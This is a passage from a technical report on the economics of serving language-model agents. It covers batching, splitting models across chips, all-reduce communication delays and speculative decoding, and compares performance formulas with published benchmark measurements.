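| 1,000 | 106 | 106,000 | 32 | 32,300 |
| 3,000 | 80 | 240,000 | 13 | 38,900 |

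An operator can choose a batch size by setting the desired speed and solving the formula for the number of agents. At 50 tokens per second, the rack can run about 7,900 agents with short contexts but only 520 with long ones. At 100 tokens per second, it can run about 1,370 and 105, and at 150, 38 and 23. Long contexts therefore reduce the number of agents about 15-fold at 50 tokens per second, but less than twofold at 150, which is near the top speed, because the fixed delay and the reading of experts take up most of the step there.

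### How well the formula fits

SemiAnalysis' *GB200 NVL72 vs B200 on Kimi K2.5* allows a check on a small instance, with about 8,000 input tokens, 1,000 output tokens and no guessed tokens. SemiAnalysis describes the B200 set-up as a pool of 16 chips, but its speeds and throughputs agree with each other only if four chips served the requests. For four chips, the calibrated formula gives the following:

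| Requests in progress | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measured time per token (ms) | 9.8 | 11.2 | 15.1 | 22.2 | 34.1 |
| Calibrated formula (ms) | 9.9 | 13.8 | 20.8 | 31.7 | 45.5 |

The formula is almost exact at four requests, but its predictions are 23% to 43% too slow at the other batch sizes. One likely reason is that it assumes experts are chosen at random, which overstates how many a batch uses. The formula also shows why the agents slowed down in this test. At 64 requests, the caches make up only about 4% of the data read in each step. The rest is weights, mostly those of experts that a smaller batch would not have used. With 128,000 tokens each, 64 agents would need 255 gigabytes of cache, which is more memory than the four chips have left.

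The formula is much too optimistic for a whole rack. A later SemiAnalysis comparison covering Kimi K2.5 and its close successors gives these points for GB200 racks. The published throughput counts input and output together, so the third column shows that figure divided by nine to give the output alone.

| Tokens/s per request | Input and output tokens/s per chip | Output tokens/s per chip | Requests in progress |
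|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 8,980 | 1,000 | about 1,200 |
| 103 | 1,545 | 170 | about 170 |
| 141 | 733 | 80 | about 27 |

At 64 tokens per second, the formula predicts 4.5 times the measured output per chip. At 103, it predicts about 1,700 output tokens per second per chip, ten times the measured figure. At 141, it is fairly close, predicting 110 against a measured 80. Processing the input accounts for some of the gap, but most of it probably comes from how the tests divided the rack. In SemiAnalysis' published GB200 tests, decoding ran on groups of 4 to 16 chips, and each group read its own copy of the weights. The formula assumes that all 72 chips share one copy, with no more delay than in a small group. Epoch AI acknowledges that the largest test runs behind its calibration were much smaller than a full rack.

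The measured points are therefore safer for estimates at short contexts, and the rack table is more useful for the effect of context length than for absolute output. In both, output per chip falls sharply as speed rises. Going from 64 to 103 tokens per second cuts output per chip almost sixfold. In another SemiAnalysis test, raising the speed from about 25 to 260 tokens per second reduced throughput per chip from about 5,900 to 200.

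### Keeping the batch full

An operator sets a maximum batch size, but the actual batch size depends on how requests arrive and finish. The simplest method, static batching, starts a group of requests together and waits for the longest to finish, so slots sit empty once the shorter ones end. Continuous batching replaces each finished request with a new one between steps. Patil (2026) credits continuous batching to the Orca serving system in *Beyond Per-Token Pricing*.

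Continuous batching cannot fill a batch if there are too few requests. Patil ran Mixtral 8x7B, an older mixture-of-experts model, on the same H100s at different loads. A million output tokens cost $15.25 at one request per second and $0.87 at 25 requests per second. A research project with a dozen agents would face the same problem.

When a batch mixes context lengths, the next step cannot begin until the chips have read the longest cache. Quilici and colleagues examined a mixed batch on GB300s and found that attention accounted for 8.4 of the 9.8 milliseconds added to each step, with the longest requests holding up the rest. Developers are working on sorting requests by length so that short ones don't wait for long ones. Until such sorting is available, estimates based on the average context length will be somewhat optimistic.

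If the server processes a long new prompt in one go, every agent in the batch has to wait. With chunked prefill, the method Epoch AI assumes, the server cuts the prompt into pieces and adds one to each decoding step. This uses arithmetic capacity that decoding leaves idle, but the chips can combine only the multiplications by weights across requests. They calculate attention separately for each request because each has its own cache, and the time this takes grows with the context.

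The server also needs a rule for how often to process new input ahead of decoding. In runs of DeepSeek V4 Pro, each chip handled attention for its own agents, but all the chips had to run the experts together. When one chip received a stream of new prompts, it kept processing input, and the agents on the other chips had to wait. Developers then made the software run decoding steps between pieces of input. Output throughput rose by 141%, and the 99th-percentile pause between tokens fell by 97%. But the median wait for a reply's first token rose from 36.5 to 59 seconds. At 50 tokens per second, an agent writes a 444-token reply in 9 seconds, so with waits this long, decoding speed has little effect on the total time per reply.

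The third arrangement gives prefill its own chips, so new prompts no longer interrupt decoding. The prefill chips must then send each finished cache to the decoding chips. In a test with MiniMax-M3, another Chinese model, the two groups of chips stored the cache in different layouts, which broke each transfer into thousands of small pieces. With only five sessions running, the slowest 1% of transfers took about 27 seconds or more. Combining the pieces before sending them cut this to 0.125 seconds.

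With separate chips, the operator must also decide in advance how much capacity each phase gets. This is difficult with agents because they start subagents in bursts. Each subagent has a fresh context with no cache to reuse, so its first request needs a full prefill. SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek V4 Pro on AgentX* compares a GB200 and a GB300 set-up with similar token speeds per agent. The wait for the first token differed much more, and was longer on the GB300 set-up because it served more sessions at once and so received more of these new prompts together. Adding prefill chips would shorten the queue, but they would be mostly idle between bursts.

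## Making each agent faster by spreading the model over more chips

Shrinking the batch stops speeding up an agent once reading the weights and the fixed delays take up nearly the whole step. On one H100, the 70-billion-weight example model generates at most 47 tokens per second, even for a lone agent. Going faster requires several chips to read different parts of the weights at the same time. The chips have to combine their results many times per token, and these delays limit how much speed extra chips can add.

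### Splitting every layer

The usual method is tensor parallelism, which gives every chip a slice of every layer. Most layers contain a block with two tables of weights that the model applies one after the other. With eight chips, the block works like this:

1. Every chip starts with the same input, a list of about 8,000 numbers for each agent's newest token.
2. Each chip reads its eighth of the first table and multiplies the input by it, which yields an eighth of the intermediate results.
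3. Each chip reads the matching eighth of the second table and multiplies its intermediate results by that. The product is a full-length list, but it contains only this chip's contribution to each number.
4. The chips exchange their lists and add them up, so that all of them end up with the same totals. This exchange is called an all-reduce.

The attention block of each layer works similarly and ends with its own all-reduce. A model with 80 layers therefore needs 160 all-reduces per token, and each one must finish before the next block can start. In fast serving, the chips have too little other work to fill the wait, according to *A Switch-Centric In-Network Architecture for Accelerating LLM Inference in Shared-Memory Network* (2026).

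*KernelSight-LM* (2026), a simulator of model serving, treats the time for an all-reduce as a fixed start-up delay plus the data size divided by the link speed. During decoding, the start-up delay is usually the larger part. Thirty agents' lists come to about half a megabyte at 16 bits per number, which an H100 can exchange in about 2 microseconds at full link speed. According to Epoch AI, the start-up delay is at least 6.8 microseconds with NVIDIA's standard communication software, and 30 microseconds in another of its modes.

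How the tables are divided also affects how much data the chips exchange. If each chip holds a strip of a table, the amount it exchanges stays the same however many chips share the work. Pope and colleagues therefore cut the tables into roughly square blocks. The amount each chip exchanges then falls in proportion to the square root of the number of chips, but each layer needs additional exchanges. They calculate that square blocks are better above about 16 chips.

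### Why extra speed looked cheap

Jacob Steinhardt's *How fast can we perform a forward pass?* (2022) argued that models could run far faster than they did, at a modest cost. A forward pass is the calculation behind one decoding step. Steinhardt supposed that each chip holds a square block of weights with m rows and m columns, at two bytes per weight, and processes a batch of b agents. Halving both m and b has these effects:

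| Work per chip for one multiplication | Amount | After halving m and b |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 2m²b operations | one eighth |
| Memory traffic | 2m² + 4mb bytes | one quarter |
| Traffic between chips | 4mb bytes | one quarter |

If all three took equally long before, the step now takes a quarter of the time, and the arithmetic units are busy for half of it. The smaller blocks require four times as many chips per copy of the model, and each copy serves half as many agents, so each agent needs eight times as many chips. Agents run four times as fast, and each token takes twice as much chip time. This calculation sets no limit on how often an operator can repeat the change, each time quadrupling the speed and doubling the chip time per token.

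One pair of measurements comes fairly close to this exchange rate. Pope and colleagues ran PaLM 540B on 64 chips with a batch of 512 and with a batch of 64. The smaller batch had eight times as many chips per agent, ran 3.3 times as fast and used 2.4 times as much chip time per token. Part of the speedup came from storing the weights at 8 bits instead of 16 in the faster run.

The exchange rate cannot hold indefinitely, because every multiplication and every exchange of data between chips takes some minimum time. Steinhardt knowingly left this out of his formula, apart from a rough allowance. He estimated that Chinchilla, a model of about 70 billion weights, needs 160 multiplications in a row, each taking 4 to 5 microseconds on A100s. That gives about 0.7 milliseconds per token, or 1,400 tokens per second. The fastest run of the similarly sized PaLM 62B in Pope and colleagues' tables took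 about 11 milliseconds per token.

The forum post *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think* puts the minimum time for any matrix multiplication on an A100 at about 4.5 microseconds, not counting communication between chips. Once each chip's share of the work is small enough to reach that minimum, splitting it further saves almost no time.

### The number of chips that gives the highest speed

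Epoch AI's *Inference Economics of Language Models* adds the communication delay to the roofline rule. In its simplest version:

step time = layers × reductions per layer × delay per reduction + (the larger of reading time and arithmetic time on one chip) / number of chips

The second part shrinks as the operator adds chips, but the first grows. Epoch AI assumes that N chips form a square grid and that each all-reduce involves one row or column of √N chips. If those chips pass data around a ring, an all-reduce takes 2(√N − 1) hops of about 1 microsecond each. With square blocks, a standard layer needs four reductions instead of two.

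Let a be the number of layers times the reductions per layer times the time for one hop, and let R be the time one chip would need to read all the weights. If the batch does not exceed the critical batch size, the step time is:

T = 2a(√N − 1) + R/N

Adding chips stops helping when the extra delay equals the reading time saved. Setting the derivative to zero gives a/√N = R/N², and therefore:

best number of chips = (R/a)^(2/3)

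shortest step = 3 × a^(2/3) × R^(1/3) − 2a

For the 70-billion-weight model at 8 bits on H100s, R is 21.2 milliseconds. With 80 layers and four reductions per layer, a is 0.32 milliseconds. The best number of chips is about 16. The table is for the critical batch size of 303 agents and contexts short enough to ignore the caches.

| Chips | Communication (ms) | Reading weights (ms) | Step (ms) | Tokens/s per agent | Chips per agent |
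|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 21.2 | 21.2 | 47 | 0.003 |
| 4 | 0.6 | 5.3 | 5.9 | 168 | 0.013 |
| 8 | 1.2 | 2.7 | 3.8 | 262 | 0.026 |
| 16 | 1.9 | 1.3 | 3.2 | 308 | 0.053 |
| 64 | 4.5 | 0.3 | 4.8 | 208 | 0.21 |

Agents run slower on 64 chips than on 8, although each uses eight times as much hardware. Going from 8 chips to 16 doubles the chips per agent but makes each agent only 18% faster.

For large models, the term 2a is small compared with the rest, so the shortest step grows with the two-thirds power of the communication delay but only with the cube root of the reading time. In the example, doubling the memory bandwidth would raise the top speed from 308 to about 410 tokens per second, while halving the time per hop would raise it to 470, with the best number of chips changing in both cases. A model with many thin layers is also slower than one with the same number of weights in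 fewer, wider layers, because every layer adds reductions.

At 16 chips, each token uses 2.4 times as much chip time as on one chip, and for very large models the formula gives a factor of three. Epoch AI itself calls these figures unrealistically low. The formula assumes that chips can send any amount of data without extra delay, so the batch can stay at its critical size even at top speed.

It is also too optimistic for small models. For Llama 3 8B at 16 bits, it predicts 966 tokens per second on 11 H100s. But *SPEAR* (2026) measured 6.0 to 6.3 milliseconds per token, or about 160 tokens per second, for a 13-billion-weight model compressed to about 4 bits, whether on two, three or four chips. A single H100 could read these weights in 2 milliseconds, so extra chips had little reading time to save. The test does not show how much of the remaining time went to all-reduces and how much to launching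 kernels.

The formula underestimates speed in one respect, because it assumes chips read nothing from memory while they wait. A layer of Llama 2 70B takes up 1.75 gigabytes at 16 bits, so 35 H100s could hold a whole layer in their on-chip caches. They could fetch the next layer's weights during an exchange, which would hide much of the delay.

### What the full model predicts for H100s

Epoch AI's full model includes several delays that the simple formula leaves out. Each all-reduce has a start-up delay of 6.8 microseconds, and each kernel launch takes about 4 microseconds. Communication between servers of eight chips is considerably slower than communication within one. The model also replaces the chips' rated speeds with the lower speeds they can sustain. With these changes, the top speed of Llama 3 70B at 8 bits falls to 152 tokens per second, on 24 H100s.

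The full model also includes the time for sending data, which grows with the batch. With 100 agents and about 10,000 numbers per token, this adds about 16 microseconds to each all-reduce. Fast serving therefore needs batches well below the critical size, which leaves arithmetic units idle and makes each token more expensive.

The next table compares two ways of running each model. The balanced set-up is the one that gives the most value per dollar, where Epoch AI assumes that a token's value rises with a power of its speed. (Epoch AI's text gives the power as about 3, chosen to match the speeds that commercial providers offered, but its table caption gives 4.) The ceiling is the highest speed possible at any cost, with one agent on the whole instance.

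| Model, 8-bit weights | Balanced: tokens/s | Chips | Batch | Chips per agent | Ceiling: tokens/s | Chips per agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 107 | 7 | 136 | 0.05 | 189 | 24 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 61 | 8 | 58 | 0.14 | 122 | 48 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 116 | 54 | 247 | 0.22 | 215 | 14 |

These are predictions for H100s, not measurements. They assume short contexts and speculative decoding, in which a small model (here Llama 3 8B) drafts tokens and the large model checks them. Epoch AI assumes that the large model accepts 80% of the drafted tokens, which raises the predicted speed of Llama 3 70B from 152 to 189 tokens per second.

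For DeepSeek-V3, going from the balanced set-up to the ceiling makes an agent 1.85 times as fast but takes 64 times as many chips per agent. That is roughly the 1.85-fold speedup multiplied by a 35-fold drop in throughput per chip, from about 530 tokens per second to 15. The ceiling needs fewer chips in total than the balanced set-up because a single agent's step reads only a few experts per layer.

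Extreme speed can take fewer chips per agent than the ceilings for the two Llama models suggest. Both models are dense, like PaLM, and Pope and colleagues could raise PaLM's batch size to 64 in decoding with negligible effect on speed. An operator of a dense model could probably serve dozens of agents at close to the ceiling, with a small fraction of the chips per agent shown in the table.

SemiAnalysis' tests of Kimi models, in which output per chip also fell steeply as speed rose, support the general pattern.

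### How speed falls with model size

The simple formula also gives a rule of thumb for dense models, which is that speed is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of weights, P. Reading time is proportional to P, and its cube root contributes a factor of P^(1/3) to the step time. The communication delay grows with the number of layers, which rose roughly with P^(1/4) in one well-known family of models. The delay enters the step time as its two-thirds power, which contributes a factor of P^(1/6). Multiplying the two factors gives P^(1/2). A model with four times as many weights should therefore run at half the speed if the operator chooses the best number of chips for each model.

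Pope and colleagues' measurements of Google's PaLM models in 2022 allow a test, because the three models share a design and differ greatly in size. Epoch AI took the fastest times from their chart:

| Model | Fastest step (ms) | Square-root rule, starting from PaLM 8B (ms) |
|---|---|---|
| PaLM 8B | 4 | 4 |
| PaLM 62B | 13 | 11 |
| PaLM 540B | 32 | 33 |

The rule fits almost exactly over the whole range but less well between neighbouring models. The time rose somewhat faster than the square root from 8 to 62 billion weights and more slowly after that. The chart readings are approximate. Pope and colleagues' text and tables give 28.5 milliseconds for the largest model and about 11 for the middle one. Three points from one model family are enough for a rough rule, but not to tell a square root from a slightly different power.

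The same experiments test how much reading time matters. Storing PaLM 540B's weights at 8 bits instead of 16 cut the fastest step from 36.9 milliseconds to 28.5, making it 1.29 times as fast. This is close to the 1.26 (the cube root of 2) expected from halving the reading time. The 64 chips could in theory read the 8-bit weights in about 7 milliseconds, a quarter of the step. Most of the remaining time must have gone to communication and other work.

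The rule also roughly matched the speeds of commercial services in 2024. Given 400 tokens per second for Llama 3 8B, it predicts 135 for a 70-billion-weight model, and the fastest provider using NVIDIA chips reached about 150.

The rule is harder to apply to mixture-of-experts models. Counting all of Kimi K2.6's weights would give 36 tokens per second, while counting only the weights each token uses would give 200. SemiAnalysis measured 141 tokens per second for Kimi models, far above the first figure. The rule doesn't estimate how many agents can run at that speed.

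### What faster links had changed by 2026

In Epoch AI's H100 model, an instance of more than eight chips spans several servers. A chip can receive 450 gigabytes per second from other chips in its server but only 50 from chips in other servers. For 64 chips, the full model's formula gives a delay of 24 microseconds per all-reduce, including 15 from the links between servers.

A GB200 rack removes this boundary for its 72 chips. Each chip has about 1.8 terabytes per second of link bandwidth, twice that of an H100. DeepSeek-V3's balanced set-up of 54 chips, which would need seven H100 servers, fits in one rack.

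New software has also cut the delay. In *Every μs Matters*, Shen, Korzh and colleagues (2026) timed all-reduces of small messages on four chips in a GB200 rack. Each took 11.0 microseconds with NVIDIA's older ring method and 2.37 with their new method. In the new method, each chip writes its partial result directly into the memory of all the others, instead of passing data around a ring, and then adds up what it receives. This takes one round of communication however many chips take part.

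The new method also spends less time checking that data has arrived. Other versions make the chips wait for signals from all their partners, which takes more than 1 microsecond each time. The new method instead attaches a marker to the data itself, or fills the receiving memory with a special value and checks for that value to change.

Shen and colleagues estimate that the shortest possible all-reduce on this hardware takes 1.4 microseconds. Writing to another chip takes 0.79 microseconds, and two trips between a processor and its on-chip cache take 0.31 microseconds each. With 64 chips, their best versions took at most about 70% longer than this minimum, or about 2.4 microseconds, which is a tenth of the delay in Epoch AI's formula for H100s.

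The 64-chip figure is for messages of only 128 bytes. A single agent's list of 8,000 numbers is 16 kilobytes, so when 64 chips all write to one another, each chip receives about a megabyte per agent. For larger batches, it is better for each chip to add up one part of the list and then share the result, which requires a second round of communication but far less data.

Even if every all-reduce took 2.4 microseconds, adding chips would bring diminishing returns. With four reductions in each of its 80 layers, the example model would spend 0.77 milliseconds per token on communication. Eight GB200 chips would read its 70 gigabytes in 1.1 milliseconds, and 64 chips would read them in 0.14. Going from 8 chips to 64 would therefore cut the step from 1.9 milliseconds to 0.9. Unlike with ring all-reduces, adding chips would make agents faster, but eight times the chips would only double the speed.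 Kernel launches would reduce the gain further.

Gains in serving have been much smaller than in single all-reduces. Shen and colleagues ran several models with a batch of 8 and contexts of 100,000 to 200,000 tokens. Their best settings shortened the time per token by 7% to 13% on four chips and by 9% to 11% on eight. For Llama 3.1 70B on four chips, the improvement was 8.7%. Long contexts limited the gain. At 42.9 gigabytes per 128,000 tokens, eight such agents have around 400 gigabytes of cache, and four GB200 chips need over 12 milliseconds to read it. The new software saves about 1.4 milliseconds over 160 all-reduces.

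*A Switch-Centric In-Network Architecture* likewise reports that all-reduces take up to 19% of decoding time on eight chips that use 8-bit numbers and get help from the hardware linking them. If so, removing the all-reduces would make agents at most 1.23 times as fast. None of these serving tests covers a model split over a whole rack, where communication should matter more.

Some newer hardware targets the delay directly. NVIDIA (2026), in *How the NVIDIA Vera Rubin Platform is Solving Agentic AI's Scale-Up Problem*, describes the Groq 3 LPX, whose chips each have 96 direct links to others and a total link bandwidth of about 2.5 terabytes per second. The software schedules every transfer in advance, so chips do not have to cope with unpredictable traffic. NVIDIA says this keeps delays fixed even across thousands of chips, but the article is promotional and its claims need independent tests.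 (These chips also keep the weights in on-chip memory, which speeds up reading.)

### Splitting by expert, by agent and by layer

Expert parallelism divides a mixture-of-experts model with less traffic between chips, because each chip holds whole experts instead of a slice of every one. The chips send each token's numbers to those holding its experts and collect the results. If a token uses 8 experts, its numbers go to at most 8 chips, even if the instance has 64. Adding chips therefore adds little traffic, whereas tensor parallelism involves more chips in every exchange. Epoch AI advises using as much expert parallelism as possible, up to one chip per expert.

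Expert parallelism helps a large batch more than a lone agent. When many agents share a step, their tokens use experts on all the chips, so all the chips read weights at the same time. A single agent's token uses the memory bandwidth of at most 8 chips in each layer, while the others are idle. The step also has to wait for the chip whose experts receive the most tokens.

Since experts make up only part of each layer, serving systems combine the two methods. *Analytical Modeling and Optimal GPU Provisioning for Disaggregated LLM Inference* (2026) describes a set-up with vLLM, a widely used serving program, in which the operator divides the chips into groups. Each group holds a full copy of the attention weights, split among its chips, and handles attention for its own agents. The experts are spread over all the groups.

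KV caches need to be divided among chips differently from the rest of the model. PaLM's attention heads all share a single set of keys and values, which keeps the cache small. But splitting attention by head means every chip needs a full copy of the cache. Pope and colleagues divided the caches by agent instead. On 64 chips with a batch of 128, this raised the longest possible context from 660 tokens to 43,000. With this division, extra chips let the instance hold more agents, but they do not shorten the time it takes to read any one agent's cache.

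Pipeline parallelism divides the model by layers. With four chips, the first might hold layers 1 to 20, the second layers 21 to 40, and so on. Each chip passes its results to the next, which requires far less communication than an all-reduce in every block. But a token must still pass through all the layers in order. For the 70-billion-weight model on H100s, each of the four chips needs 5.3 milliseconds to read its share of the weights, and they read one after another. The token therefore takes 21.2 milliseconds, as long as on a single chip with enough memory, plus the time for the transfers. With tensor parallelism, all four chips read at once and the token takes 5.9 milliseconds.

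To keep every chip in a four-stage pipeline busy, the operator has to split the agents into four batches, one at each stage. Running four copies of the model would divide the agents in the same way without any transfers. Epoch AI concludes that pipelines are useful only when a copy would not otherwise fit in memory. Even then, they make sense only at low speeds, because memory capacity stops being the constraint above about 42 tokens per second on an H100. Chips with very little memory are an exception.

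A small-scale test is consistent with this. *Benchmarking LLM Inference on Desktop-Scale NVIDIA Grace Blackwell Clusters* (2026) compared the two methods on a pair of DGX Sparks, NVIDIA desktop machines with only 273 gigabytes per second of memory bandwidth. Tensor parallelism did better than a two-stage pipeline, partly because of fast communication between the machines. But on an otherwise idle system, compressing the weights from 16 bits to 4 reduced response time more than adding a second machine by either method.

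## Buying more speed with guessed tokens and faster memory

Adding chips shortens the time a decoding step spends reading weights, but not the time it spends on exchanges between chips or kernel launches. An operator who wants faster agents can also guess tokens ahead, so that one step can produce several, or run the model on chips with much faster memory. Guessing tokens adds little time to each step when batches are small, and it does not change the distribution of the model's output. Faster memory shortens every step, but it holds so little that a large model needs a lot of hardware.

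### Drafting tokens and checking them in one pass

Speculative decoding pairs the large model with a small, fast one. The small model drafts a few tokens, and the large model checks them all in a single pass. It can do this because, as in prefill, the tokens already exist. Leviathan, Kalman and Matias (2022), in *Fast Inference from Transformers via Speculative Decoding*, describe one round as follows:

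1. The small model writes γ tokens one after another. The software records the probability q that the small model gave each of them.
2. The large model processes all γ tokens in one pass. This yields its own probability p for each token, and also its probabilities for the token that would follow the last one.
3. Starting with the first token, the software accepts each one with probability min(1, p/q). It always keeps a token that the large model considers at least as likely as the small model did.
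4. At the first rejection, the software discards that token and everything after it. It then draws a replacement, giving each possible token a chance proportional to max(0, p − q).
5. If it accepts all γ tokens, it draws one more from the probabilities the large model has already computed.

Every round produces at least one token, so the large model never needs more passes than in ordinary decoding.

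The replacement rule gives the output the same distribution as the large model's. Suppose the large model gives "yes" a probability of 60% and "no" 40%, while the small model gives them 80% and 20%. The small model drafts "yes" 80% of the time and the software keeps three quarters of these drafts, so "yes" comes out 60% of the time. The software keeps every drafted "no", which adds 20%. In the remaining 20% of cases, the software rejects a "yes" and always replaces it with "no", because only "no" has a positive p − q, and this brings the total for "no" to 40%.

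The same holds for any two distributions. A token is drafted and accepted with probability q × min(1, p/q), which is the smaller of p and q. Replacements then add any remaining probability, bringing each token's total to p.

Real systems can still produce slightly different text when they use guessed tokens. *Speculative Decoding* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) found differences even when the model always picked its most likely token, because chips round numbers differently depending on how they group the work. Changing the batch size had the same effect without any guessing, and the replies did not become consistently longer or shorter.

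The acceptance rate α is the average chance that a drafted token survives. In the example it is 60% + 20%, or 80%. Epoch AI measured rates between 70% and 90% for pairs of Llama models. If every guess has the same independent chance, then:

expected tokens per pass = 1 + α + α² + … + α^γ = (1 − α^(γ+1)) / (1 − α)

At an acceptance rate of 80% and four guesses, this comes to 3.36 tokens per pass. Epoch AI's formula gives 2.95 because it leaves out the extra token in step 5, and so allows at most four tokens per pass instead of five. The higher figure is correct for software that draws the extra token, which takes no additional pass.

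The small model's running time reduces this gain. If one of its passes takes a fraction c of the large model's time, the speedup is the number of tokens per pass divided by 1 + γc. Liu and colleagues put c at about 12.5% for Llama 3 70B with a small model of 1 billion weights, and at an estimated 37.5% for Qwen3-8B with one of 0.6 billion. With 80% acceptance and four guesses (γ = 4), the speedup would be 2.2 for the first pair and 1.3 for the second.

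An n-gram drafter takes almost no time: it looks for an earlier passage that ends in the same words as the current text and copies what came next. This suits code editing, where much of the output repeats the input. Liu and colleagues found that n-gram drafting beat trained drafters on code editing when the overlap was high, but did worse on most other tasks.

### Why the gain shrinks as the batch grows

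With four guessed tokens, the large model processes five positions per agent in each pass. It applies each weight to as many positions as it would with a batch five times as large, and the extra arithmetic adds no time as long as the arithmetic units would otherwise be idle.

The next table applies this to the 70-billion-weight example model on H100s, where each position takes 0.07 milliseconds of arithmetic and reading the weights takes 21.2 milliseconds. It leaves out drafting time and the caches.

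| Batch size | 1 | 60 | 100 | 200 | 300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens/s per agent, ordinary decoding | 47 | 47 | 47 | 47 | 47 |
| Step with four guesses (ms) | 21.2 | 21.2 | 35 | 70 | 105 |
| Tokens/s per agent with four guesses | 159 | 159 | 96 | 48 | 32 |

With up to about 60 agents, guessing tokens makes every agent 3.4 times as fast on the same chips, so throughput per chip rises by the same factor. Shrinking the batch or spreading the model over more chips also speeds up agents, but both use more hardware for each agent.

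Guessing tokens no longer speeds up the agents at 200 agents, and at 300 it slows them down. The chips process five positions for every 3.36 tokens they produce, so each token takes 1.49 times as much arithmetic. An operator can reduce the loss by guessing fewer tokens at a time when the system is busy. With a single guess, the chips process two positions for every 1.8 tokens, so each token takes only 1.11 times as much arithmetic.

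With long contexts, guessing should help at larger batch sizes, because one reading of an agent's cache serves all five positions. *Efficient Speculative Decoding for Llama at Scale* (2025) notes that cache reads can keep decoding limited by memory even in large batches. Models with multi-head latent attention, such as DeepSeek-V3, should gain less from guessing when contexts are long. Epoch AI calculates that their extra attention arithmetic often becomes the limit at contexts as short as 10,000 tokens.

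Guessing tokens may save less time in mixture-of-experts models at small batch sizes, because different positions use different experts. In a model that uses 8 of 256 experts per token, one position reads about 3% of the expert weights and five positions read about 15%, if experts are chosen at random. For a lone agent, each step would then read 4.7 times as many expert weights to produce 3.36 times as many tokens. Guessing could still save time, because each step's fixed delays are spread over more tokens.

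At a batch of 300, the chips already read nearly all the experts, so guesses add almost no reading. That batch is also far below the arithmetic limit. For Kimi K2.6 on B200s, four guesses per agent would lower the critical batch size from about 8,800 agents to about 1,760. By this reasoning, such a model should benefit most from guessing in medium-sized and large batches.

### What the tests show

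Liu and colleagues tested several kinds of speculative decoding in vLLM on H100s, mostly with three guessed tokens per pass. One of them, EAGLE, drafts tokens with a small extra layer attached to the large model. On school mathematics problems, EAGLE made Llama 3.1 8B 1.73 times as fast at a batch size of 1, but only 1.21 times as fast at 128.

On recorded chats, going from 1 agent to 32 cut the speedup from 1.68 to 1.61 for Llama 3.1 8B, and from 1.96 to 1.72 for Llama 3 70B on four chips. Liu and colleagues attribute the larger drop to the 70B system already having little spare arithmetic capacity. This is doubtful, because splitting a model over four chips does not lower its critical batch size, and 32 agents with four positions each make 128 positions, well below the H100's limit of 295 at 16 bits. A more likely cause is the exchanges between chips, which carry more data when there are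 more positions, though the experiment does not isolate their effect.

The same study shows that guessing too many tokens can slow decoding. Some systems draft a tree of alternative continuations instead of a single line. For Qwen3-8B at a batch size of 1, a tree of 21 tokens raised the speedup from 1.65 to 1.85. Tokens gained per pass rose only from 2.25 to 2.92, although the large model had to check seven times as many guesses. At a batch size of 64, the tree made decoding slower than it was without guessing on every task.

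Agents may lose the benefit sooner as batch size grows. *AgentSpec* (Wang, Miao and colleagues, 2026) tested a coding agent based on Qwen3-8B on programming-contest problems. EAGLE-3, a later version of EAGLE, made the agent more than 2.5 times as fast at a batch size of 1. Above a maximum batch of 32, the drafters tested were slower than ordinary decoding. The large model rejected 53% of EAGLE-3's guesses and 89% of the n-gram drafter's, and checking guesses took up chip time that was no longer idle.

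Wang and colleagues also propose a drafter for agents. It copies only from earlier text of the same kind, such as previous reasoning or previous tool calls for the same task, because most of the repetition occurs there. It also makes more guesses for agents whose earlier text is more repetitive. In their tests, the rejection rate fell to 26%, and the method was always faster than ordinary decoding, by up to 2.02 times. The method requires the agent software to label the parts of its text.

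The batch size at which guessing stops helping differs between systems. EAGLE still gave a speedup at 128 agents in Liu and colleagues' test. In *Efficient Speculative Decoding for Llama at Scale*, the speedup fell with batch size for Llama 4 Maverick, a model of about 400 billion weights, but rose for Llama 3.1 8B. The Maverick result conflicts with the argument that mixture-of-experts models should benefit more in larger batches, so operators need to test guessing on their actual model and workload.

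The gain also varies with server load. *An Interpretable Latency Model for Speculative Decoding in LLM Serving* (Kong, 2026) explains why speedups often shrink when requests arrive faster. This affects fast agents less than most users, because an operator who wants high speed already keeps batches small.

### Multi-token prediction and diffusion models

Developers now often build the drafter into the model, so the operator needs no separate small model. In multi-token prediction (MTP), they train extra output layers together with the main model to predict tokens beyond the next one. Liu and colleagues measured speedups of 1.3 to 1.8 times for GLM-4.5-Air on hard science questions. The model's published weights contain only one such layer, which the software has to reuse for each further guess. The acceptance rate fell from 92% for the first guess to 68% for the second and 38% for the third.

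More recent tests gave larger gains for a single stream of tokens. Zeng and Zanette (2026), in *Speculative Decoding Is Less Speculative Than You Think*, used H200 chips and obtained these speeds on a mix of general tasks:

| Model, drafter and serving software | Ordinary tokens/s | With drafter | Speedup | With drafter and DICE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B, MTP, SGLang | 136 | 300 | 2.20 | 320 |
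| Qwen3.6-35B, MTP, SGLang | 223 | 466 | 2.09 | 517 |
| Qwen3.8-27B, EAGLE-4, SGLang | 127 | 405 | 3.19 | 452 |
| Nemotron 3.5 120B, EAGLE-4, SGLang | 129 | 363 | 2.81 | 404 |
| Nemotron 3.5 120B, EAGLE-4, vLLM | 208 | 444 | 2.14 | 485 |

The two Nemotron rows show why a speedup on its own can mislead. SGLang has the higher speedup only because its ordinary decoding is slower, but vLLM delivers more tokens per second.

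DICE, the method in the last column, is Zeng and Zanette's own. The acceptance test compares p/q with a random number between 0 and 1, and DICE draws this number before the small model starts drafting. Suppose the small model gives a token a probability of 50%. If the random number is 0.1, the token will be accepted if the large model gives it at least 5%, so it makes sense to draft further along that path. If the number is 0.9, the large model has to give it at least 45%, so it makes more sense to prepare alternatives. The output distribution stays the same. In these five tests, DICE added 7% to 12%.

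Older results in the same study fit the concern about experts. EAGLE-2 made Mixtral 8x7B 1.5 times as fast and the dense Qwen2-72B 3 times as fast. This is weak evidence because the models differ in other ways. Qwen3.6-35B and Nemotron are also mixture-of-experts models, yet they became more than twice as fast.

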